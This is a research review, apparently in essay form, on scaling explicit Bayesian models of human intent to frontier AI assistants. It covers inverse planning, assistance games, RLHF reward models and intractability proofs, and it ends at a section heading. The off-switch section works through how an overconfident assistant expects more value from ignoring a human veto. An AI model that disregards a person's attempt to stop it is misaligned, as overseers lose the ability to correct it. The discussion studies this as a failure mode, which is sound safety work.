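# Can explicit Bayesian models of human intent scale to frontier AI systems?

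## How a Bayesian model of intent works, and what scaling it would require

An explicit Bayesian model of intent is a computer model that estimates what a person wants based on what they do or say. It contains a list of goals the person might have, a prior probability for each goal, and a human model, which gives the probability that someone with a given goal would act or speak in a given way. The model then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to update the probability of each goal based on the person's behaviour. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

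Cognitive scientists built Bayesian models of intent to explain how people read each other's actions, and AI researchers used the same mathematics to build machines that help people without exact instructions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the early helpers operated in small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Frontier AI assistants, the most capable chatbots and agents built on large language models, work for people whose goals nobody can list in advance. Those people explain what they want in ordinary language, often badly, and hand over tasks that may run for hours. It is unclear whether a method that starts from a list of goals can work for these assistants, and much depends on the details of the method.

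### From actions back to goals

A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer has the opposite problem: the actions are visible, and the observer must ask which goal would have led a sensible planner to choose them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do roughly this when they watch each other, and tested the idea against people's judgements about figures moving through mazes. In symbols, inverse planning is

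$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal}).$$

The middle term is the likelihood, which comes from the human model, and the last term is the prior. The sign ∝ means that one multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each goal, then divides by the total for all goals so that the results sum to 1. Every term also depends on the surroundings. For example, a detour around a wall is weaker evidence of a change of mind than a detour across an open floor.

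The likelihood takes the most work, because it requires a theory of how goals produce actions. That theory is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule (possibly random) for how each action changes the state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how much the person wants it. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, the state consisted of the positions of the figure, the walls and the objects. The figure could stay put or move in eight directions, and each move had a reward of about −1 until it reached its goal. Changing the goal changes the reward function, and therefore the best route. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

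Real people do not always take the best route. Boltzmann rationality is the standard allowance for this. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s, \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least, for someone whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best possible. The derivation does not establish whether people's actual mistakes follow this formula.

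### Tea or a snack

Suppose someone walks into a kitchen wanting either tea or a snack, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. A step toward the kettle is worth 2 to a person who wants tea and 0 to a person who wants a snack. The values are reversed for a step toward the fridge.

With $\beta = 1$, a person who wants tea steps toward the kettle with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$, and a person who wants a snack does so with probability 0.12. If the person takes one step toward the kettle, multiplying these probabilities by the priors gives 0.44 for tea and 0.06 for a snack, and dividing by their sum gives a posterior of 0.88 for tea. A second step toward the kettle raises the posterior for tea to 0.98.

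With $\beta = 0.2$ the two likelihoods are only 0.60 and 0.40. One step now gives tea a probability of 0.60, and two steps give 0.69. It takes five steps to reach the 0.88 that the other observer had after one. In this example the posterior for tea after $n$ steps toward the kettle is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta n}},$$

so $\beta$ and the number of steps matter only through their product. Assuming a more rational person has exactly the same effect on the posterior as seeing more evidence. This is probably the best way to see why the choice of $\beta$ matters so much. An observer who sets it too high becomes sure too early, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, by theory and experiment, that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful for inferring rewards.

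A different human model can reverse the conclusion. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered a person who goes out to eat three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. If the human model allows only random mistakes, the natural reading is that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also allowed for temptation by multiplying a reward at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$, so that a nearby treat can outweigh a better meal farther away. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

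They modeled this person as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary computer code with random choices in it. One short function picks an action with Boltzmann probabilities. Another evaluates each action by simulating the person's later choices, and the two functions call each other. A general inference algorithm then runs the program against the observations and returns a joint posterior over preferences, false beliefs and strength of temptation. A researcher can add a new human weakness by editing a line or two, without deriving a new inference method.

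The observer can also be wrong because its list of goals is incomplete. If the person in the kitchen is going to open a window above the kettle, the observer with $\beta = 1$ still ends up assigning tea a probability of 0.98, because opening the window isn't on its list. Researchers use "misspecification" for errors in either the human model or the set of goals.

### From watching to helping

Inverse reinforcement learning is the AI version of the observer's problem of finding the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises. Usually, many reward functions fit the behaviour. Some methods use an extra criterion to choose one, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell (2021) sets out in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, returns a posterior over all of them. "Inverse planning", a term from psychology, and "Bayesian inverse reinforcement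 learning", a term from engineering, name nearly the same calculation.

An assistant has to act on what it learns about a person's goals, not just infer them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone drink coffee in the morning. The robot should learn to get coffee for the person, not for itself. The paper also argues that an expert who simply does the job well is often a poor teacher. It addresses both problems with a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human and the assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows at the start. The assistant has a prior over $\theta$ and learns from what the human does. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task, $\theta$ could be the set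 of tests that the finished program should pass.

A small example from the 2016 paper shows why the game differs from passive watching. A person values paperclips at $\theta$ each and staples at $1-\theta$, and the robot at first considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips. A person who maximises the value of their own two items makes two paperclips. The robot learns only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it estimates 0.75 on average and makes 90 paperclips, for a joint total of 47.8. If the person had instead made one of each to signal near indifference, the robot could have made 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person's items would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot's would be worth 3.2 more. This works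 only if the robot expects signals, so its model of the human must also account for signalling.

To act well in such a game, the assistant has to solve a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden and the decision-maker sees only clues to it. The standard approach is to assign a probability to each possible hidden state and choose actions according to these probabilities, which are together called a belief state. In an assistance game the hidden part is the goal, so the belief state is the posterior over goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and this posterior. But the theorem is about behaviour, so a neural network that takes the whole history as input could in principle act just as well without containing a list of goals.

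*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which a new hidden state arises each round and only the human sees it.

### How today's assistants get their grasp of intent

The standard recipe for frontier assistants does not include such a posterior. It begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A network that predicts that much human writing presumably learns a lot about what people tend to mean by their requests.

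Developers then train the network on examples of good answers, and after that on judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores a response, to those comparisons. Further training pushes the assistant toward responses with high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the canonical reward model as a Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that most reward-based RLHF algorithms still adopt it. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt,

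$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. A response that scores 2 points higher wins with probability 0.88, as in the kitchen example. So the industry already relies on an explicit but crude human model, in which a person makes a single choice between two finished answers with one fixed level of noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) confirms that standard methods hold $\beta$ fixed for all the feedback.

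RLHF normally leaves out the full Bayesian update over reward functions. Jeon and colleagues call this update "often intractable", so developers instead look for the one reward function that makes the comparisons most probable. This point estimate can give a response a score of 3.1, but it can't show that the true score might as easily be 1 or 5. *RewardUQ* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard reward models. To address the problem, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends either training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ, or treating the last layer of the network in a Bayesian way.

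Even with these repairs, the reward model would not produce a posterior over what one user wants. Its scores combine the preferences of everyone who supplied comparisons, so its uncertainty is about a shared standard of quality. It may assign a high probability to a tidy answer being better than a messy one without estimating whether this user wants tea. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that when people with different unstated circumstances supply the comparisons, ordinary preference learning behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the alternatives. Pooling preferences this way gives too little weight to a few people who care a great deal, such as the low-income students in the paper's example who need information about a grant.

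The third ingredient is written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude is meant to attend to a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", the standards a person would not think to mention, such as not switching to another programming language halfway. It should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want and ask for clarification when there is genuine ambiguity. Anthropic reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the document at various stages of training and has Claude generate training material from it, including rankings of possible responses.

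The constitution's wording closely matches what a Bayesian model of intent is meant to do. "The most plausible interpretation" is the goal with the highest posterior probability, and "genuine ambiguity" is a posterior in which no goal is clearly the most probable. But the constitution contains no list of goals, no prior and no likelihood. Any weighing of interpretations happens inside the network, which learned it from data, and no one can read it off directly.

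### Why anyone wants the posterior

Advocates of explicit models think that last point matters a great deal. In *Research Statement*, Tan argues for assistants that keep a coherent model of the world and of the user's goals, so that instructions have a "well-defined semantics" and the assistant stays "appropriately uncertain" about what the user is after. An engineer can inspect such a model, see that it assigns tea a probability of 0.98, and trace that number to two steps and an assumed $\beta$ of 1. If the number is wrong, the fault lies in the goal list, the prior, the human model or an approximation, and the engineer can check each one.

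A posterior also gives a principled way to decide when to ask. Suppose that switching on the kettle is worth 1 if the person wants tea and −1 if not, that leaving it off is worth 0, and that asking first always gets a true answer but subtracts 0.1 for the annoyance. If the probability that the person wants tea is 0.60, going ahead is worth 0.20 on average and asking is worth 0.50. At 0.98, going ahead is worth 0.96 and asking is worth 0.88. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF supplies no comparable incentive, because the aim of producing a single highly rated response discourages clarifying questions. That seems right for the simplest form of RLHF, but it is less clear for an assistant whose developers also train it on a document that includes instructions to ask.

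The argument about deference has the most to do with safety. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human stop it. If the human stops every bad plan and no good ones, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone without being programmed with a special rule to do so.

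The kitchen example shows how this can fail. If the assistant gives tea a probability of 0.98, acting at once is worth 0.96 and waiting for a possible veto is worth 0.98. But if the person gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, the value of waiting drops to 0.93, and the assistant expects to do better by ignoring the person. An assistant that saw the same two steps but assumed $\beta = 0.2$ would give tea a probability of 0.69. Acting would then be worth 0.38 and waiting 0.64, so it would wait. Deference therefore depends on the assistant not being overconfident, and a wrong model of the human can make it overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference should sometimes lapse. For example, a self-driving car should not give a toddler on board an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a human of limited rationality,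 where the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty, and warns against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

None of these papers proves that the uncertainty has to be represented as an explicit list of goals. A network with well-calibrated implicit uncertainty would have the same reasons to ask questions and defer to people. People can check an explicit list, which is very useful if the rest of the method works but much less so otherwise.

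### Tractability, accuracy and benefit

Whether it holds up at the scale of a frontier assistant comes down to three tests.

A model of intent is tractable if a computer can work out the posterior and use it to choose a good action in the time a user will wait. The kitchen example has only two goals and two actions. Twenty yes-or-no preferences about a piece of software make about a million possible goals, and inverse planning has to work out how a person would plan for each goal it considers. Language makes this harder because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over everything the person could have said. A thousand-word vocabulary allows $10^{30}$ ten-word strings. Nobody proposes to enumerate them, so every serious attempt uses an approximation, which can miss the right goal even if it is fast. One such method is sequential Monte Carlo, which tracks a limited set of weighted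 guesses.

A posterior is accurate if it usually gives a high probability to the true goals of real people and its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the goals given 0.9, about nine in ten turn out to be correct. Success with simulated people is weaker evidence of accuracy, since the simulated person often follows the same human model that the assistant assumes.

The remaining test is whether an explicit model improves on a learned model without explicit goals. Even if an explicit model is fast and accurate enough, it may not be worth building if an ordinary language model does as well with the same information. The comparison has to use current systems, because an advantage over the language models of 2023 may not hold against those of late 2026. It also has to cover more than the average score. If an assistant using an explicit model completed only as many tasks as one without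 it, but timed its questions better or deferred more reliably when a person objected, it would still deliver much of what advocates of explicit models promise.

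## Complexity proofs: when inferring and serving goals becomes intractable

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A proof that a problem is intractable covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. Researchers have proved such results for inferring goals and for the separate problem of acting well while unsure of them.

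### Hard problems and easy cases

Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, although this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproven. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They are at least as hard as the problems in NP, and probably harder.

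*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference between polynomial and exponential running times with an imaginary computer. For an input of size 50, an algorithm that needs $n^2$ steps finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that needs $2^n$ steps takes about 357 years. At the same speed, checking every combination of 20 yes-or-no goals (about a million) takes 10.5 seconds, and checking every combination of 40 (about a trillion) takes four months. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more goals in the same time.

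NP-hard problems can have easy cases. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) gives the example of a travelling salesperson who wants a short route through many cities. This is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the salesperson can go round it. If a few cities lie inside the circle, the problem is still fairly easy, and it gets harder as their number grows. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some parameter $k$ (here, the number of cities inside) if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\,n^c$, where $n$ is the input size and $c$ is a constant. $f$ may grow very fast, but the algorithm can still handle very large inputs if $k$ is small.

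The most important parameter for Bayesian models is treewidth. A Bayesian network is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. Its treewidth is low if the variables form small clusters with few links between them, and high if many links connect variables across the whole diagram. To measure it, one sorts the variables into overlapping bags, arranged in a tree, so that variables that interact directly share a bag. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, using the sorting that makes the largest bag as small as possible. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* reports that finding the most probable setting of the unobserved variables takes time of order $c^{tw} n$, where $c$ is the number of values per variable, $tw$ the treewidth and $n$ the number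 of variables. With a thousand yes-or-no variables, that is roughly 32,000 steps at treewidth 5 and $10^{15}$ steps at treewidth 40.

### Several goals at once

Baker and colleagues tested three versions of inverse planning, in which a person has one fixed goal, a goal that can change along the way, or a series of subgoals serving a single higher goal. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that all three are tractable. Each action depends only on the current state and one current goal, so the network is a long chain of small clusters, and watching for longer adds clusters without making any of them bigger. They put the treewidths at no more than 4, 5 and 6. Blokpoel's 2010 master's thesis of the same title gives 3, 4 and 5, which also makes all three tractable and matches the definition of treewidth as one less than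 the number of variables in the largest bag, since the largest bags contain 4, 5 and 6 variables.

But people often want several things at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. None of the three models can represent this combination of wants directly. One could treat every combination as a single goal, but then the list of goals doubles with each new yes-or-no want. Complexity theorists don't accept this as a solution, because inference would be fast only relative to the length of an exponentially long list.

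Blokpoel and colleagues therefore defined a version in which an action can depend on many goal variables at once, and proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard. The proof shows that anyone who could do this quickly could also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as

$$(G_1 \lor \lnot G_2 \lor \lnot G_3) \land (G_3 \lor G_4 \lor \lnot G_5),$$

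where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, with at most three variables.

Blokpoel and colleagues translate the formula into a goal inference problem by turning each variable into a goal that a person either has or lacks, and each clause into an action. The person takes the action with probability 1 if their goals satisfy the clause, and with probability 0 otherwise. The second clause might describe someone who opens a window if they want fresh air, want to call a neighbour, or aren't trying to save heat. The state of the world records whether all the actions so far have happened. The observer sees every action happen and must find a set of goals that explains them all, which is the same as finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

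This is easy with five goals. Of the 32 combinations, 24 explain both actions, and if all 32 were equally likely beforehand, each of the 24 has a posterior probability of 1/24. With hundreds of goals and clauses, combinations that explain the actions may be very rare, and no known method finds them quickly in every case.

Goal inference can stay intractable whether there are few observations or many. A single action can depend on all the goals, and extra actions may have nothing to do with them. A long transcript of someone's work could easily contain many unrelated actions. Limiting each variable to a few values doesn't help on its own either, because the proof uses only two values, true and false.

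Blokpoel and colleagues found that inference is tractable if the person has few goals at once, or if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. Their proofs assumed that every variable has a bounded number of values, and this assumption matters more than the thesis suggested. Zeppi and Blokpoel report a fuller analysis from 2013, in which either restriction is enough only if each goal variable also has few possible values. Having few goals isn't enough on its own because three goals with a thousand possible values each already make a billion combinations.

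The benefit of a clear winner falls off quickly. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, describes an algorithm whose running time is proportional to

$$2^{\log q / \log(1-q)}\, n$$

when the best explanation has probability $q$. The first factor is about 1.03 at $q = 0.9$ and 2 at $q = 0.5$, but 3.8 million at $q = 0.1$. An assistant that is 90% sure of each of 20 unrelated preferences gives the best combination a probability of only 0.12. In that case it can work out each preference separately, so low treewidth rescues it. The trouble comes when preferences interact and no combination stands out.

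Hidden variables that the observer doesn't need to infer, such as what the person has noticed or believes, make inference harder because the observer has to add up the probabilities of all their possible values for each combination of goals. Kwisthout shows that neither low treewidth nor a highly probable best explanation is then enough by itself to make inference tractable. Inference is tractable if the best explanation is highly probable and either the treewidth is low or there are few hidden variables.

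### Approximate answers are hard to guarantee

Kwisthout argues that letting an assistant settle for an approximate answer doesn't make the problem tractable in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation that is at least half as probable as the best one, or a thousandth, or any other fixed fraction. This is because, in the translation from 3SAT, every combination of goals that fails to explain the actions has probability zero, so even a very poor approximation would have to satisfy the whole formula. Replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities, as a Boltzmann model of human error would, doesn't remove the problem.

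Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that "approximation" can mean at least three things. An answer can be nearly as probable as the best one, resemble the best one, or be likely to be the best one. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Two readings of a request may be almost equally probable but disagree on every detail, while a reading that gets 19 of 20 details right may have a low probability as a whole. For an assistant, the reading with 19 correct details will often be more useful. Anyone who says that a model of intent is "approximately" right should therefore specify which kind of approximation they mean.

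Sampling can also become intractable. Kwisthout and van Rooij consider an observer who wants the explanation that is best under the largest number of settings of the hidden variables. The observer picks a random setting, finds the best explanation for it, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If one explanation is best in 80% of the settings, 17 samples are enough to find it with 95% confidence, according to a standard statistical bound. At 51%, the bound rises to about 15,000 samples, and as the share gets closer to 50%, the number can become exponential in the number of hidden variables.

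This sampling method is tractable when treewidth is low, each variable has few values, and the hidden variables seldom change the answer. Computing the exact answer is still intractable under these conditions, so approximation helps, but only when the problem has the right structure.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An assistant on a long task may also have to track what the user believes, including about the assistant's own work. Van de Pol and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic, which represents each person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds and updates them as events occur. They proved that working out who believes what after a series of events is PSPACE-complete.

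Van de Pol and colleagues found that inferring beliefs is NP-hard even with one person and no nesting beyond a single belief, although many psychologists had suspected that the difficulty came from nesting, as in "you believe that I believe that you believe". Limiting both the number of updates, $u$, and the number of events that might have happened at each update, $e$, makes the problem tractable, because the model can grow by a factor of $e^u$. In a classic psychological test, Anne may or may not move a marble while Sally is out of the room, which makes two possible events. Twenty such steps could make the model about a million times bigger. The logic used in the proof contains no probabilities, so the result applies to Bayesian models only by analogy, but it suggests that long tasks are a greater threat to tractability than subtle social reasoning.

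### Acting on the posterior

An assistant that could compute its posterior instantly would still have to solve a POMDP. A complete plan for a POMDP must specify an action for every sequence of clues that might arrive. With two actions and two possible clues per step, a five-step plan has 31 decision points, which allows about two billion different plans. For ten steps, the number of plans has 308 digits. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but solving a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.

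Assistance games are easier to solve than general team problems, in which each player makes private observations and has to reason about what the other has seen. General team problems are NEXP-complete, which makes them harder than NP-complete problems, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that in an assistance game the goal is the only private information. The game can therefore be treated as the problem of a coordinator who doesn't know the goal and gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "step left if you want tea and right if you want a snack". The coordinator solves an ordinary POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a goal.

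This is exponentially easier than the general team problem, but a thousand world states and a million goals still make a billion hidden states. The coordinator also has to choose among $10^{20}$ rules at every step if the human has ten possible actions and there are twenty possible goals.

Later researchers found a method exponentially faster than the original reduction, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. It uses a Bellman update, a formula that computes the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the value of the situations that may follow. In this version, the human picks the best action for each goal, given how the robot will interpret it, and the robot interprets the action with that in mind. Lazarski and Fisac still judge the method too slow for an assistant to run while someone waits, because it has to plan over all the beliefs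 the robot might come to hold.

### Games that one round can settle

Lazarski and Fisac looked for assistance games that avoid this planning altogether. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human places the third and the robot the fourth. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

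Suppose the robot is literal-minded and assumes that the human acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the low shape has to place the block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place it in either position, so a perfectly rational person chooses the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the low shape is $b$, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

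The robot's probability for the low shape can therefore rise only from 0.2 to 0.33. It still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the human starts with the top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by placing its block at the side. Whenever the prior for the low shape is below one third, nothing the human does will produce that shape. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

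The ceiling disappears if the robot expects the human to think about how it will react. Lazarski and Fisac start with a literal-minded robot that usually takes the action it thinks best. With a prior of 0.2 and the robot's $\beta$ set to 1, a human who wants the tall shape can expect a reward of 1.76 from placing a block on top but only 1.32 from placing it at the side, because the top position leaves the robot in no doubt. A human who wants the low shape still does better by placing the block at the side. A second robot that understands this can treat the side as a signal for the low shape and the top as a signal for the tall one. If the human is perfectly rational, this robot becomes certain after one move.

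Lazarski and Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to games they call action-separable. In these games, every goal has at least one action that signals it unambiguously, and the human gives up nothing by taking that action. Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable and, if so, solves it in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

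That is fast for a small game, but each goal needs its own signal, so there must be at least as many human actions as goals. With a million goals, the algorithm takes at least a trillion steps for each action available to the robot. A person who can only place a block in one of two positions can't single out one goal from a million in one move. Language offers enough different signals, and stating a wish often takes little effort, but people rarely state all their wishes at once. Lazarski and Fisac don't cover games in which one action fits several goals, leaving them to future work.

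The method also depends on the human knowing the code. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape and choose between side and top at random, as the literal-minded robot assumes. That robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The robot that looks for signals is right only 60% of the time, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. Milli and Dragan had already raised this kind of objection. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the second robot at least gives people a way to get either shape, which helps anyone who learns how it responds.

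### What worst-case proofs rule out

An NP-hardness proof means that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. It doesn't show how often those inputs occur, and few users are likely to have goals that resemble a difficult 3SAT formula. Language models without explicit goals have no advantage here, because a neural network that answers after a limited amount of computation can't find the most probable combination of goals in every case either.

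Defenders of explicit models therefore need to identify the structure that makes ordinary cases easy. Kwisthout and van Rooij ask for a precise definition of the approximation, a list of the quantities assumed to stay small, a proof that the approximation is tractable when they do, and evidence that they stay small in practice. They report that *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) met part of this standard. In its model, recognising a speaker's intention is tractable if one intention is clearly the most probable and the speaker has few other practical goals. A short factual question probably meets both conditions, while a request to redesign a company's software may meet neither.

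The number of possible values for each goal is the hardest quantity to keep small. Zeppi and Blokpoel examined the idea that culture, through shared norms, teaching and imitation, makes people predictable enough to understand. They found no known cultural process that would limit the possible goals in the way the proofs require. They suggest that some other process might pick out the few goals worth considering, but deciding what is relevant is a notoriously difficult problem.

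*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives an example of such a process. People watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. The paper's model used the visible letters to suggest candidate words and then tested them by inverse planning, so it never had to search the whole vocabulary. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of goals, with a fraction of the computation. Misleading letters could also lead it to the wrong words, much as they did the human participants.

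## Theorems and simulations on wrong human models

The complexity results concern how long the posterior takes to compute, assuming that the human model is correct. If the model is wrong, computing the posterior faster does not correct it. Theorists have asked whether behaviour can reveal goals at all when nobody knows how good people are at pursuing them, and how far a small error in the human model can distort the inferred goal.

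### Any goal can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone.

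They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Their paper includes a poker example that makes this concrete. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except a pair of tens. She can call or fold, and she calls. Suppose that calling is worth 1 to someone who wants to win money, and folding is worth −1. Here are five explanations of what she did:

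| What Alice wants | Value of calling | Value of folding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | 1 | −1 | Takes the better action |
| To lose money | −1 | 1 | Takes the worse action |
| To do whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the better action |
| To avoid whatever she does | −1 | 0 | Takes the worse action |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Calls regardless |

All five explanations give calling a probability of 1, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior equals the prior. Watching Alice play another thousand hands wouldn't help, because the observer could extend each explanation to cover whatever she did next. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can often reduce by watching a rational person in many environments.

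The obvious remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, an explanation 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable.

This remedy fails because the last three explanations in the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are about as short as an explanation can be. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate Alice's behaviour, and the degenerate ones contain almost nothing else. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner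 would need to include the size of each such effect.

The explanation that Alice wants to lose money is longer than the degenerate ones but hardly longer than the true one, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

These results hold for any programming language in which such small edits are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are much longer than degenerate ones. They point out in support that people disagree within and across cultures about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the opposite reward remains.

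Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. This is the "easy" problem because real observers have much less data and computing power. It is still unsolved because the table doesn't show which actions are mistakes. An assistant that copied the person would copy the mistakes too. If Christiano is right, faster algorithms and more data would not be enough to make explicit models of intent accurate.

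### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Stuart Russell's reply uses the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In principle, Kasparov could have wanted to lose every game and been terrible at losing. Nobody believes this, because people assume that others are usually trying to get what they want and have some ability to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that people make this assumption. They call such beliefs "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. But they also argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions, so an engineer has to put them in.

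Armstrong later proposed that large language models could supply them. People constantly write about what others want and where they go wrong, so a model trained on that writing could infer that Alice probably wants money. This seems like the most promising answer for an assistant that uses language. But the explicit model's assumptions about human error would then come from a network whose outputs are hard to inspect, trained on writers who don't all agree.

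Observers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two versions of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other is attracted to Bob and wants him to win, so she estimates her chance from how confidently he plays and calls if it is below one half. Both may call in this hand, for different reasons. To use this evidence, an observer would need to know what each part of the reasoning refers to, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a few lines of labelled code.

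Explicit Bayesian models usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner from the start. Boltzmann rationality, for example, rules out an Alice who always takes the worse action. This raises the question of how accurate the assumed planner has to be.

### How much a small error can cost

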